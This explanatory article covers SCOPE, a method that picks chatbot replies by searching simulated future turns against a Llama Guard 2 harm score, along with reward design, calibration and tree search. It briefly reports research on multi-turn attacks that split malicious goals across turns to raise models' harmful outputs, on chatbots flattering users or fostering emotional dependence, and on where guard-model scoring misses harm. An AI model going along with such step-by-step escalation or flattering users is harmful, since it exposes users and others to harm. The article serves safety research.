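# Planning chat replies against a harmfulness score: can look-ahead search make language models safer?

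## What does it mean to plan a chat reply against a harmfulness score?

Conversation planning is a method for choosing a chatbot's next reply by estimating how the conversation would continue after each possible reply. Modern chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. An LLM run five times on the same message, with some randomness, will usually produce five different answers, so a developer needs a rule for which one the user sees. If the aim is safety, the simplest rule is to show the reply that looks least harmful. Conversation planning instead shows the reply after which the conversation as a whole is likely to turn out least harmful.

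*Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this second rule. Its system, SCOPE, has the same three parts as simpler systems: an LLM drafts several candidate replies (five in the experiments), a guard model scores text for harm, and a selector picks the one reply the user sees.

A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that judges whether a text or conversation is unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known one, which classifies both users' prompts and chatbots' responses according to a list of risks. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a later model in the same family that takes four inputs: numbered descriptions of the unsafe categories, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself,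 and the format for the answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", lists the categories that the text violates. SCOPE takes a number from Llama Guard 2 instead of a word, because a selector has to rank replies. It derives the harmfulness reward from that number, and the reward is higher when the conversation is less harmful. The guard model also reads the user's messages, so a conversation can score badly because of something the user wrote.

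The simplest selector, called greedy, picks the candidate with the best immediate score. Chen and colleagues compare SCOPE with two greedy versions. 0-step greedy scores each candidate alone. 1-step greedy also uses a user simulator, a second LLM that stands in for the human. The simulator writes five possible answers to each of the five candidates, and the selector picks the candidate with the best average score over those answers. Neither version estimates anything beyond the user's next message.

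### Why look past the next message

Harm in chat can build up over turns that each look acceptable, where a turn is one chatbot reply together with the user message that follows it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and says nothing prohibited. But over many sessions it may keep confirming the same account until the person finds it hard to consider any other. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system, and they say that a long conversation is not harmful in itself.

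Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured a more deliberate version of the problem in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. They tried each of 132 malicious goals both as one message containing the whole request and as a conversation in which a simulated user worked towards the goal step by step. The harm score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 9.85% with the single message to 86.36% with the conversation. It rose from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and from zero to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini. The gap is probably wider than it would be for harmful requests in general, because Guo and colleagues kept only goals that break down naturally into at least three stages.

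Ordinary users run into something similar. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for replies that flatter users, encourage emotional dependence or break related rules. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which a later reply broke the rules after the first had followed them. Recent models broke the rules more often when tested on these conversations than on opening messages. The 229 cases show that the pattern exists but give little idea of how common it is, because Huang and colleagues selected them for having a late violation.

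Conversations do not always drift this way. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an unmodified baseline model kept high safety scores across 20-turn conversations. Only the models that the researchers had deliberately made harmful got significantly worse after the second turn. So look-ahead, the practice of estimating future turns before choosing the current reply, has drift to catch in only some conversations.

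### Two replies about vaping

Chen and colleagues explain the idea with an example about vaping. A user sends a message, and the LLM drafts two candidate replies, A and B. Llama Guard 2 finds both harmless, so scoring only the replies gives no reason to prefer either. Simulating the following turns reveals a difference, because after B there is some chance that the user will write something harmful. "Vapes" and "drugs" are close in meaning, and a conversation about one can lead to the other. The planner therefore picks A.

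The example comes without probabilities, so the ones below are invented. Harm runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful).

| Invented numbers | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of the reply itself | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the user turns to drugs next | 5% | 30% |
| Harm score of the turn if that happens | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harm score of the turn if it does not | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected harm of the turn | 0.059 | 0.254 |

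The last row gives the expected harm of each reply, with each outcome weighted by its probability. It is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059 for reply A and 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.254 for reply B. B's expected harm is more than four times A's, even though the two replies have identical scores and the conversation stays harmless 70% of the time after B.

The difference comes entirely from the second row, which is a prediction of how people answer rather than an observation. If the true chance after B were also 5%, the planner would be rejecting a good reply because of an error in its simulator.

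Chen and colleagues also give an example of SCOPE's real output for the opening message "Do you believe in love at first sight?" One candidate reply spoke of feeling a "strong, intense connection" with someone, and SCOPE gave it a value of −0.3. Another recommended getting to know a person before judging and received a better score, −0.12. Llama Guard 2 does not detect harm in the first phrase. SCOPE scored it lower because the model had learned from past conversations that such wording sometimes comes before sexual content. Chen and colleagues concede that whether a hint of physical intimacy leads to anything harmful depends on the user. Most people would find both replies unobjectionable, so the method is acting on quite faint signals.

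### The conversation as a decision process

To compute such comparisons over several turns, Chen and colleagues describe the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of choices with uncertain results. The approach has a history in dialogue research. According to *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), a 2023 system called GDP-Zero had already treated dialogue planning in this way and searched a tree of possible continuations at the moment of choosing. The process has four ingredients:

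- The state, *s*, is the whole conversation so far, ending in a user message.
- The action, *a*, is the reply that the chatbot shows, which the selector takes from the set of candidates *A*.
- The transition function, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), is the probability that the conversation moves from state *s* to state *s′* after reply *a*. It covers the part nobody controls, namely what the user writes back.
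- The reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), is a number for that one turn. It can depend on both the reply and the user's answer, and the developer chooses it beforehand. Here it is the harmfulness reward.

The best reply in state *s* is then

$$a_s^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

In words: for each candidate, go through every answer the user might give, work out how good the conversation would be after that answer, and average the results by probability. The "arg max" at the front picks the candidate with the highest average. Inside the brackets, *R* covers the current turn, and *V*(*s′*) stands for everything after it:

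$$V(s') = \max_{a' \in A} \sum_{s''} T(s',a',s'')\,\bigl(R(s',a',s'') + \gamma V(s'')\bigr)$$

This is the same calculation moved one turn into the future, where *a′* is the chatbot's next reply and *s″* is the state after the user has answered it. Taking the "max" assumes that the chatbot will keep choosing well, so the calculation penalizes a risky reply only slightly if a good follow-up can make the conversation safe again.

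Two settings limit how much future turns count. The horizon is the number of turns included, which Chen and colleagues set to five in their evaluation. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. They set it to 0.9, so the second turn counts for 90% as much as the first, the third for 81%, and the fifth for about 66%. With γ at zero, nothing after the user's next message counts, and the method becomes 1-step greedy selection.

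A change to the vaping example shows what the extra turns can add. The invented numbers stay the same, but the user's first answer is now harmless whichever reply the chatbot gives. Drugs can come up only one turn later, with a 5% chance after reply A and a 30% chance after reply B, however well the chatbot replies in between. The reward is the negative of the harm score, so reply A is worth −0.02 + 0.9 × (−0.059), or about −0.073, and reply B is worth −0.02 + 0.9 × (−0.254), or about −0.249. The two replies tie under 0-step greedy, and also under 1-step greedy, because the first turn scores −0.02 either way, but a planner with a horizon of two turns picks A.

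Nobody can solve the equation exactly for real conversations. If the model considered five candidate replies per turn and users had only five possible answers to each, there would be 25 continuations after one turn and almost ten million after five. SCOPE therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples only some of these continuations.

Two features of the model limit what even a perfect search could achieve. First, the state contains only the text, so a worried parent and a teenager who type the same words are in the same state, and *T* has to average over them. Guo and colleagues include this gap in their own formal model, in which the simulated user has a private goal that the safety system must infer from the conversation alone. Second, planning helps only when different candidate replies lead to different user responses. If a determined user will ask for the same dangerous thing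 next whatever the chatbot writes now, *T* is the same for every candidate, and looking ahead gives no reason to prefer one of them. The vaping case suits the method because the reply changes what an undecided user says next.

### Searching across turns, searching within a reply, and training

In this field, "search" refers to two different procedures, and people easily confuse both with training. Evidence for any one of the three does not support the other two.

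The equation describes a search across turns. The branches of the tree consist of whole replies and whole user answers, and the search chooses among finished drafts. It requires a model of the user, since half of each branch is text the user might write.

Search can also happen on a smaller scale, within a single reply. An LLM writes a reply piece by piece, and a search procedure can keep several unfinished versions going at once and drop the weaker ones. SCOPE drafts its five candidates with one such procedure, diverse beam search, which is meant to make them differ from one another. A developer could also add a safety score to steer the search away from harmful wording while the reply is still incomplete. But this search ends with the reply and doesn't include the user's response, so it could not tell the two vaping replies apart unless the safety score already included a forecast of how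 the conversation would continue.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. Chen and colleagues accept that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can teach an LLM to account for later turns if developers do it correctly. But they object to how much this requires. Developers need preference labels from people and repeated training, and they have to do it again if they want a different reward for a different product. SCOPE leaves the chatbot's weights alone, so Chen and colleagues call their setting "training-free", though SCOPE does need a trained transition model, a smaller network that predicts the next state of the conversation. They train it once, in advance, on existing conversations.

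Look-ahead can also be part of training. Guo and colleagues built TrajSafe, a separate monitor model that reads the conversation and, when it detects a risk, adds an instruction to the chatbot's context, such as to ask what the user intends. During training, the monitor drafts several interventions at the same point, and a simulated conversation continues from each. A reward based partly on a guard model's harm score then determines how the monitor's weights change, while the chatbot's weights stay fixed. In use, the monitor gives one piece of feedback per turn without building a search tree. Any foresight it has comes from the branching conversations in its training, whereas SCOPE searches again before every reply.

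## How is harmfulness turned into a reward?

A planner can avoid only the harm that its reward measures. SCOPE takes its harmfulness reward from Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that Meta built on its Llama 3 language model and released in April 2024.

### What Llama Guard 2 counts as harm

Meta's model card lists eleven hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content. These follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons.

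The definitions of these categories determine which conversations lose points. "Non-violent crimes" includes making or using controlled drugs, so a chat that moves from vapes to drugs can count as harmful. "Specialized advice" covers medical, legal and financial advice, so a chatbot may lose points for answering an everyday question about a medicine. All eleven of Meta's definitions describe a chatbot's responses (for most crimes, responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them), so they fit a user's message less well.

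None of the eleven categories covers flattery or emotional dependence, the problems that Huang and colleagues found in later replies of real ChatGPT conversations. If the guard model rates every turn of such a conversation as harmless, a longer horizon doesn't help the planner avoid these problems. Developers can add their own categories to the guard model's instructions, but in a forum thread titled *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, one of the model's developers conceded that it might still generalize poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation, and suggested training it further on examples of the new category.

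Llama Guard 2 did well on its own categories in Meta's internal test. *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a page by the hosting company Featherless, gives an F1 score of 0.915, against 0.665 for the first Llama Guard. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. *Llama Guard 2 (8B)*, a page by another vendor, AIML API, gives a false positive rate of 0.040, meaning that the model flagged about 4 in 100 safe texts.

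Meta has since released two successors. Llama Guard 3 had much lower false positive rates than Llama Guard 2 on Meta's internal test, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which reproduces Meta's description. Llama Guard 4 followed in April 2025. It also reads images, and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* mentions an added category for the abuse of code-running tools. Meta evaluated it on a different test from the one used for Llama Guard 2, giving every category equal weight. In the results that NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and flagged 11% of safe ones, for an F1 score of 61%, and it beat Llama Guard 3 by 8 points. The drop from Llama Guard 2's 0.915 to 0.61 therefore reflects the change of test more than any difference between the models, and developers need to test a guard model on the kind of conversation they want it to score.

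### From a verdict to a number

The guard model already computes the number that a selector needs. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), an LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Meta's card recommends using the probability of the first token as the model's "unsafe" score. A developer who needs a yes-or-no decision can set a threshold on that score.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, turned the same probabilities into a reward for training. They used it in a comparison method called GRPO, in which an LLM writes eight replies to one prompt and learns to favor the ones that score above the group's average. The safety reward was

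$$r_{\text{safety}} = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the reward is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Dividing by the sum excludes the other tokens, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

A continuous reward is more useful than a yes-or-no one when all eight replies are safe. A yes-or-no reward would be the same for every reply, so the model would learn nothing about safety from the group. With the continuous reward, a reply at 0.99 still earns more than one at 0.97. GRPO also divides each reply's distance from the group's average by the group's spread. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, four replies at 0.97 and four at 0.99 therefore produce as strong a training signal as four at 0.2 and four at 0.9. Training on such groups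 relies heavily on the second decimal place of the guard model's scores.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, used only Llama Guard 3's verdict, not the continuous score, to remove unsafe examples before training. They summarized safety as the average of three rates of harmful replies and one rate of refusing harmless requests. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, this average fell from 48.2% to 29.7% with ThinkSafe and to 37.0% with GRPO. This doesn't settle which kind of score is better, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. For example, ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse when it writes its example answers to harmful prompts. The result does suggest that a verdict is enough for filtering training data.

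SCOPE takes its number from a slightly earlier stage of the guard model. Llama Guard 2 condenses a conversation into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and its last layer multiplies that vector by fixed weights to produce raw scores. Chen and colleagues use this linear output as the harm score and take its negative as the reward. Their own example values show that it is not a probability. For candidate replies to the question about love at first sight, 1-step greedy gave averages from −1.14 to 5.0. (SCOPE's values for the same replies look smaller partly because Chen and colleagues scaled down the rewards during the search.)

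SCOPE takes the harmfulness score from the same guard-model vector that it uses to represent the conversation while planning, so it needs no separate reward model for harmfulness. For a reward that the guard model doesn't supply, such as the length of the user's messages, Chen and colleagues label pieces of conversation with the quantity they want and train a small network to predict it from the vector.

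### Whose words count

A developer could score only the chatbot's replies instead of scoring the user's words too. Chen and colleagues mention this alternative but leave its effects for future research.

Counting the user's text in the score helps because a message about drugs is an early warning that the chatbot will soon have to answer it. In the vaping example, replies A and B score differently only because of this warning. If only the chatbot's text counted, the two replies would stay tied unless the simulation also predicted a harmful answer from the chatbot later on.

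However, people sometimes need to write things that a guard model flags. A user who admits to thoughts of suicide may lower the conversation's score, even though Meta's definition of the self-harm category covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A planner that maximizes the score will then prefer replies that make the user less likely to bring up the subject, which can steer a person away from asking for help. Scoring only the chatbot's text removes this incentive, but it also loses the early warning that the user's messages can give.

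### Rewarding the change in score

The guard model reads the whole conversation each time, so adding up its scores turn by turn would count the same harmful message repeatedly. SCOPE avoids this by rewarding each turn for how much it lowers the harm score. The reward for turn *t* is *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t*−1), where *F*(*t*) is the negative of the harm score after turn *t* and *F*(0) is the value before the chatbot has replied.

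This works for a running total. If *F* were minus the number of harmful words so far, the difference would be minus the number of harmful words in the latest turn, which is what a developer would want to penalize. But a guard model's score is a judgment on the text, and it can improve after getting worse, in which case the planner receives a positive reward.

To see how much this matters, add up the discounted rewards over a search of *D* turns:

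$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{D} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl(F(t) - F(t-1)\bigr)$$

Every state in the middle of the conversation appears in this sum twice. *F*(2), for example, has a plus sign and the weight γ as the end of turn 2, and a minus sign and the weight γ² as the start of turn 3. The difference between the two weights is all that remains, and for any middle state it is γ^(*t*−1) − γ^*t*, or (1 − γ)γ^(*t*−1). Only the first and last states appear once. So the sum becomes

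$$G = -F(0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{D-1}\gamma^{t-1}F(t) + \gamma^{D-1}F(D)$$

*F*(0) is the same for every candidate reply, so it cannot affect the choice. The remaining weights add up to 1, and for a search of five turns they are:

| Discount factor γ | *F*(1) | *F*(2) | *F*(3) | *F*(4) | *F*(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 (SCOPE) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.656 |
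| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With SCOPE's discount factor of 0.9, the state after the fifth turn has a weight of almost two thirds. In a six-turn search, the depth at which Chen and colleagues timed the method, the last state still has a weight of 0.59.

This happens even though discounting shrinks later rewards. Each reward is a change in harmfulness, so the next turn's reward cancels most of a turn's effect on the total. The last turn of the search has no next turn, so its effect is not cancelled.

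The vaping example used a simpler reward, the negative of each turn's own harm score. If its invented numbers are instead harm scores for the whole conversation so far, the corrected reward over two turns is about −0.055 for reply A and −0.231 for reply B, leaving out the *F*(0) term they share, so the planner still picks A.

### Harm in the middle of a conversation

Suppose the harm score is zero throughout, except after the third turn, when it jumps to 0.9. The planner receives a reward of −0.9 × 0.81, or −0.729, for the jump. One turn later the score returns to zero, and the planner receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. The total reward is about −0.073. A conversation that stayed harmless for four turns and ended with a harm score of just 0.11 would have about the same total.

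SCOPE plans again before every reply, but this doesn't fix the problem, because even when the harmful turn is the next one, its state, *F*(1), has a weight of only 0.1.

How serious this is depends on the guard model. If the score stays low once the text contains something harmful, the planner still receives the full penalty at the final state. If the score mostly depends on the latest messages, a change of subject can remove nearly all of the penalty. Chen and colleagues' evaluation couldn't easily reveal the difference, because they also computed the reported reward from the final conversation.

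### Other ways to add up harm

A developer could combine the same scores by a different rule. The example below has three candidate replies, X, Y and Z, each followed by one predicted conversation of four turns. After X, the user writes something harmful in the second turn and the chatbot then calms the conversation down. After Y, the conversation is slightly harmful throughout. After Z, it is harmless until the last turn. The scores are invented, and the chatbot picks the reply with the lowest number.

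| | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score after turn 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Harm score after turn 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Harm score after turn 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Harm score after turn 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | |
| SCOPE's discounted change, as harm | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | X |
| Final state only | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | X |
| Worst turn | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Y |
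| Chance of ever being harmful | 76% | 68% | 49% | Z |
| Worst of the chatbot's own replies | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | X |

SCOPE's rule and the final-state rule make the same choice, as expected, because the last of the four states has a weight of 0.729. The worst-turn rule selects Y, whose harmfulness never exceeds 0.25. Z has the lowest chance of ever being harmful, since Y carries a 25% risk in each of the four turns. The last row applies the worst-turn rule to the chatbot's text alone, and the choice returns to X because the spike in the second turn came from the user's text.

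The right rule depends on the kind of harm. If the second turn after X contains working instructions for a weapon, the user keeps them however the chat ends, so the final state is the wrong thing to measure. If that turn contains an angry outburst and the chat ends calmly, the final state is a fair summary of the conversation. Scoring the worst turn seems the safer default for a general chatbot that may face either kind of harm, because a good ending can't cancel a bad turn. But after one bad turn, milder ones add nothing to the penalty, so the planner gains less by steering the conversation back.

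The chance of ever being harmful seems to be what most people care about, but it is the hardest quantity to compute. The percentages in the table are correct only if each score is a probability and the four turns are independent. Real turns are not independent, since each state contains all the text of the one before. In the extreme case where a conversation is either harmful at its worst turn or never harmful, the chances fall to 70%, 25% and 40%, and the choice changes from Z to Y.

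Both of these rules also require the planner to keep track of earlier scores. SCOPE's reward compares only two neighboring states, whereas a worst-turn planner has to store the worst score so far in each rollout and penalize a turn only for exceeding it. This is a small change to the search, but it would make the planner very sensitive to a single mistaken score, which usually has little effect under SCOPE's rule unless it falls on the last turn.

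### A smooth score is not a probability of harm

Two of the rules in the table would pick a different reply if the invented scores meant something slightly different. Suppose people checked conversations like those after Y and found that a score of 0.25 corresponds to real harm only 5% of the time. Y's chance of ever being harmful would fall from 68% to 19%, and Y would beat Z.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that a quarter of all conversations scoring 0.25 turn out to be harmful. A smooth score only has to change gradually as the text changes. The ratio in Lee and colleagues' formula is smooth and looks like a probability, but they describe it as the guard model's confidence, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues report testing its calibration. The accuracy figures for Llama Guard 2 don't show that its scores are calibrated, because a model can sort texts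 into safe and unsafe very well while its scores are all much too high or too low.

The scale of the reward hardly matters for 0-step greedy selection, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same choice. It matters more for look-ahead, which averages over possible futures, because an average depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

Suppose the raw safety score is the guard model's raw score for "safe" minus its raw score for "unsafe". Lee and colleagues' reward is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), the probability of a "safe" verdict. Suppose also that one reply always leads to a conversation with a raw score of 3, while another leads to a score of 6 with a probability of 90% and −6 otherwise. The second reply has the higher average raw score, 4.8, but the first has the higher average reward, because its chance of an "unsafe" verdict is 4.7%,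 compared with an average of 10.2% for the second. When raw scores are averaged, the gain from making a very safe conversation extremely safe outweighs a one-in-ten chance of a conversation that is almost certainly unsafe.

Chen and colleagues rightly argue that small errors in the estimated rewards are harmless as long as the best reply still ranks first. In this example, though, the guard model ranks the conversations correctly, and the choice of reply changes only because of the units. SCOPE uses the raw units.

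Developers could improve calibration by having people label a sample of conversations and adjusting the scores to match. But even a perfectly calibrated score would only give the chance that a text breaks one of the eleven rules, not how serious the violation is. For example, a text that certainly describes illegal drug use would score as more harmful than one with a 60% chance of containing usable instructions for nerve gas.

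## How does the search choose a reply?

SCOPE estimates the value of each candidate reply with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom described in 2006 and which later became famous through programs that play Go. The search builds a tree of possible futures from the current conversation. Each branch adds one chatbot reply and one user answer. The search extends the tree one rollout (a simulated continuation of the conversation) at a time and gives more rollouts to replies that have done well so far.

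### The four steps of a rollout

1. **Select.** Start at the root and move down the tree, taking the reply with the best selection score at each state, until you reach a state that has an untried reply.
2. **Expand.** Try one of the untried replies, draw a possible user answer, and add the resulting state to the tree. In SCOPE, each new state comes with five candidate replies of its own.
3. **Simulate.** Continue from the new state with randomly drawn replies and answers until the conversation reaches the maximum depth, and add up the discounted rewards.
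4. **Update.** Use this total to correct the estimated value of every reply on the path.

The selection score of reply *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average total reward of the rollouts that have used this reply. *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has chosen the reply there. The square root is a bonus for replies the search has rarely chosen. It grows slowly as the search visits the state and shrinks each time the search picks that reply. Without it, the search might never retry a reply whose first rollout went badly. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. Chen and colleagues use 0.1 because they scale the rewards down, and a bigger bonus would outweigh *Q*.

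After a rollout with total reward *R̂*, the update is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\left(1-\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\right) + \frac{\hat R}{N(s,a)}$$

where *N*(*s*, *a*) already includes the new rollout. This is just a way to keep an average up to date without storing all the old rewards. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) gives the same running average as the standard rule. In the main text of the SCOPE paper, the first fraction has *N*(*s*) in place of *N*(*s*, *a*), which is probably a misprint. With four visits to the state and two to the reply, the weights would add up to 1.25, and *Q* would no longer be an average. The paper's appendix has the correct version.

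When the time is up, SCOPE shows the user the candidate with the highest *Q*.

### A search with four rollouts

The example below has two candidate replies, A and B, and four rollouts. The rewards are invented, λ is 0.1, and the table shows only the first level of the tree. The search can compute a selection score only after it has tried both replies.

| Rollout | Score of A | Score of B | Reply tried | Total reward | *Q*(A) afterwards | *Q*(B) afterwards |
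|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | −0.20 | −0.20 | – |
| 2 | – | – | B | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.117 | −0.017 | B | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −0.095 | −0.106 | A | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.18 |

The search tries each reply once in the first two rollouts. Before the third, both replies have the same bonus, 0.1 × √(log 2 / 1) = 0.083, so the search picks B for its better average. This time the simulated conversation goes worse, and B's average falls to −0.18.

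B still has the better average before the fourth rollout, but the search picks A because A's bonus is now large enough to put it ahead. A's bonus is 0.1 × √(log 3 / 1) = 0.105, while B's is 0.1 × √(log 3 / 2) = 0.074. The fourth rollout raises A's average to −0.12, and the chatbot shows reply A.

That result depended heavily on luck, because the chatbot would have shown B if the fourth rollout had returned −0.20 again. *GLIDE* (2026) explains that the estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true values only if the search tries every action infinitely often. When time is limited, how much to trust the choice therefore depends on how many rollouts the search can complete.

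### When a language model plays the user

In the ordinary version of the method, an LLM writes out the simulated conversations in full. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) took this approach with GDP-Zero in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. GDP-Zero's task was to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. Within the search, ChatGPT proposed persuasive moves, wrote both sides of the conversation, and estimated how close the user was to donating. To make that estimate, GDP-Zero asked the simulated user directly about donating, sampled ten answers, and converted them into a score between −1 (no donation) and 1 (donation).

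GDP-Zero searches over types of move, such as an emotional appeal, and then picks the wording. It chooses the move with the most visits, whereas SCOPE chooses the reply with the highest average. The two rules usually agree after a long search, because the search visits good moves more often. After a short search, a reply may have the highest average because of a single lucky rollout.

Yu and colleagues measured how long each turn took and how often a judge, again ChatGPT, found the planned reply more persuasive than one written without planning:

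| Rollouts | Time per turn | Planned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 s | 50.9% |
| 20 | 75 s | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 s | 59.3% |

The last row is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that ordinary MCTS needs 740 seconds per turn to plan reasonably well. Each rollout took less than 4 seconds in the first three rows but almost 15 in the last, and at the earlier pace 50 rollouts would have taken about three minutes. Rate limits on OpenAI's service, which Yu and colleagues mention, may explain part of the jump. Yu and colleagues also got a preference rate of 57.8% from only 10 rollouts, in 36 seconds, by giving untried moves a higher starting value. When crowdworkers talked to GDP-Zero, with about 35 seconds of simulation, they rated it more convincing than ChatGPT without planning (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5). Useful planning therefore took roughly half a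 minute rather than twelve minutes. That is still far too long for a chat, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest speeding it up by searching several branches in parallel or reusing parts of the previous tree.

Researchers still use the ordinary version. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) applies it to choosing which of several LLMs should write the next reply. Each rollout continues until the simulated user ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a maximum length. As in GDP-Zero, an LLM has to write every simulated message token by token, even though most of this text belongs to conversations that will never happen.

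### Planning with vectors instead of text

SCOPE writes no text during the search. After the chatbot has drafted its five candidates, Llama Guard 2 reads the conversation and condenses it into its vector of 4,096 numbers, which Chen and colleagues treat as a point in semantic space, the space in which a model represents meaning. The guard model then reads the conversation again with each candidate added. Subtracting the first vector from the new one gives the direction in which that candidate moves the conversation:

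$$\tilde a = f(s + a) - f(s)$$

Here *f* is the guard model's reading of a text, *s* + *a* is the conversation with the reply added, and the tilde marks a vector. This requires six readings by an 8-billion-parameter model, which take much less compute than having it write anything.

From then on, SCOPE simulates the conversation with two small networks, which together make up its transition model. The first uses the current point to predict the direction of the chatbot's next reply. The second uses the current point and the reply's direction to predict where the conversation will be after the user answers. The guard model's last layer converts each predicted point into a harm score, and the reward for the turn is the drop in that score.

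An invented example with 2 numbers instead of 4,096 shows one simulated turn. The conversation is at the point (2, 1), and a reply moves it by (0.5, 0.2) to (2.5, 1.2). The second network predicts that the user's answer will move it to (3, 2.4). If the last layer's weights are 0.1 and 0.4, the harm score rises over the turn from 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.26, so the reward is −0.66. The next turn starts from (3, 2.4).

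Since these futures contain no words, a developer who wonders why SCOPE rejected a reply can't read the conversation it predicted, whereas they can read the dialogue GDP-Zero simulates.

Chen and colleagues trained the networks on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and LLMs. Training took about six to eight hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Most of the chatbot replies in this collection come from Vicuna, an older open model, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the candidate replies in the experiments. SCOPE therefore starts from Llama's drafts but predicts the later turns as if the chatbot were similar to Vicuna. Chen and colleagues list the fixed transition models as a limitation and suggest training them further on conversations with the chatbot being used, or with the individual user if that user agrees.

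### Predicting an answer that could go several ways

People can answer the same reply in many ways, but an ordinary network gives only one prediction. If it is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the average of the possible answers. In the earlier vaping example, reply B led to talk about drugs 30% of the time. The network would predict a point 30% of the way from the harmless conversation to the one about drugs, and that point may not match any real conversation.

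Chen and colleagues tried two ways to produce varied predictions. The first is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task. SCOPE has a four-member ensemble for each of its two predictions, and the members differ in their random starting weights and in how the data was split for training. SCOPE draws random futures by using different members. But each member was still trained to predict an average, so the differences between members mostly reflect accidents of training and don't show how differently people might answer. As expected, the ensemble's predictions pointed in roughly the right direction but were shorter than the real movements, which Chen and colleagues attributed to averaging.

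The second is a mixture density network, which outputs a probability distribution instead of a single point. SCOPE's version combines 256 bell curves (Gaussians). For each one, the network predicts a center, a width in every dimension, and a probability φ. To simulate an answer, the program picks a curve according to these probabilities and draws a random point from it. If the answer will probably be harmless but might be about drugs, the network can represent the two possibilities as separate clusters.

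At first the mixture density network predicted the conversation's movements well but often got the harm score wrong. This can happen because the harm score depends on only one weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Two predictions can be equally far from the true point, and one of them will have the right harm score if its error happens to leave that sum unchanged. The standard training loss gives this sum no special importance. Chen and colleagues therefore added the harm score to the loss:

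$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{256}\phi_k\; p_k(\text{movement})\; p_k(\text{harm score})$$

The first *p* is the likelihood of the observed movement under curve *k*, and the second is the likelihood of the observed harm score. The network now has a low loss only if it predicts both well. The second term needs no extra network, because the guard model's last layer is linear and turns each bell curve over points into a bell curve over harm scores. The formula treats the movement and the harm score as independent. Chen and colleagues know that they aren't, since one determines the other, but treating them this way gives the harm score extra weight.

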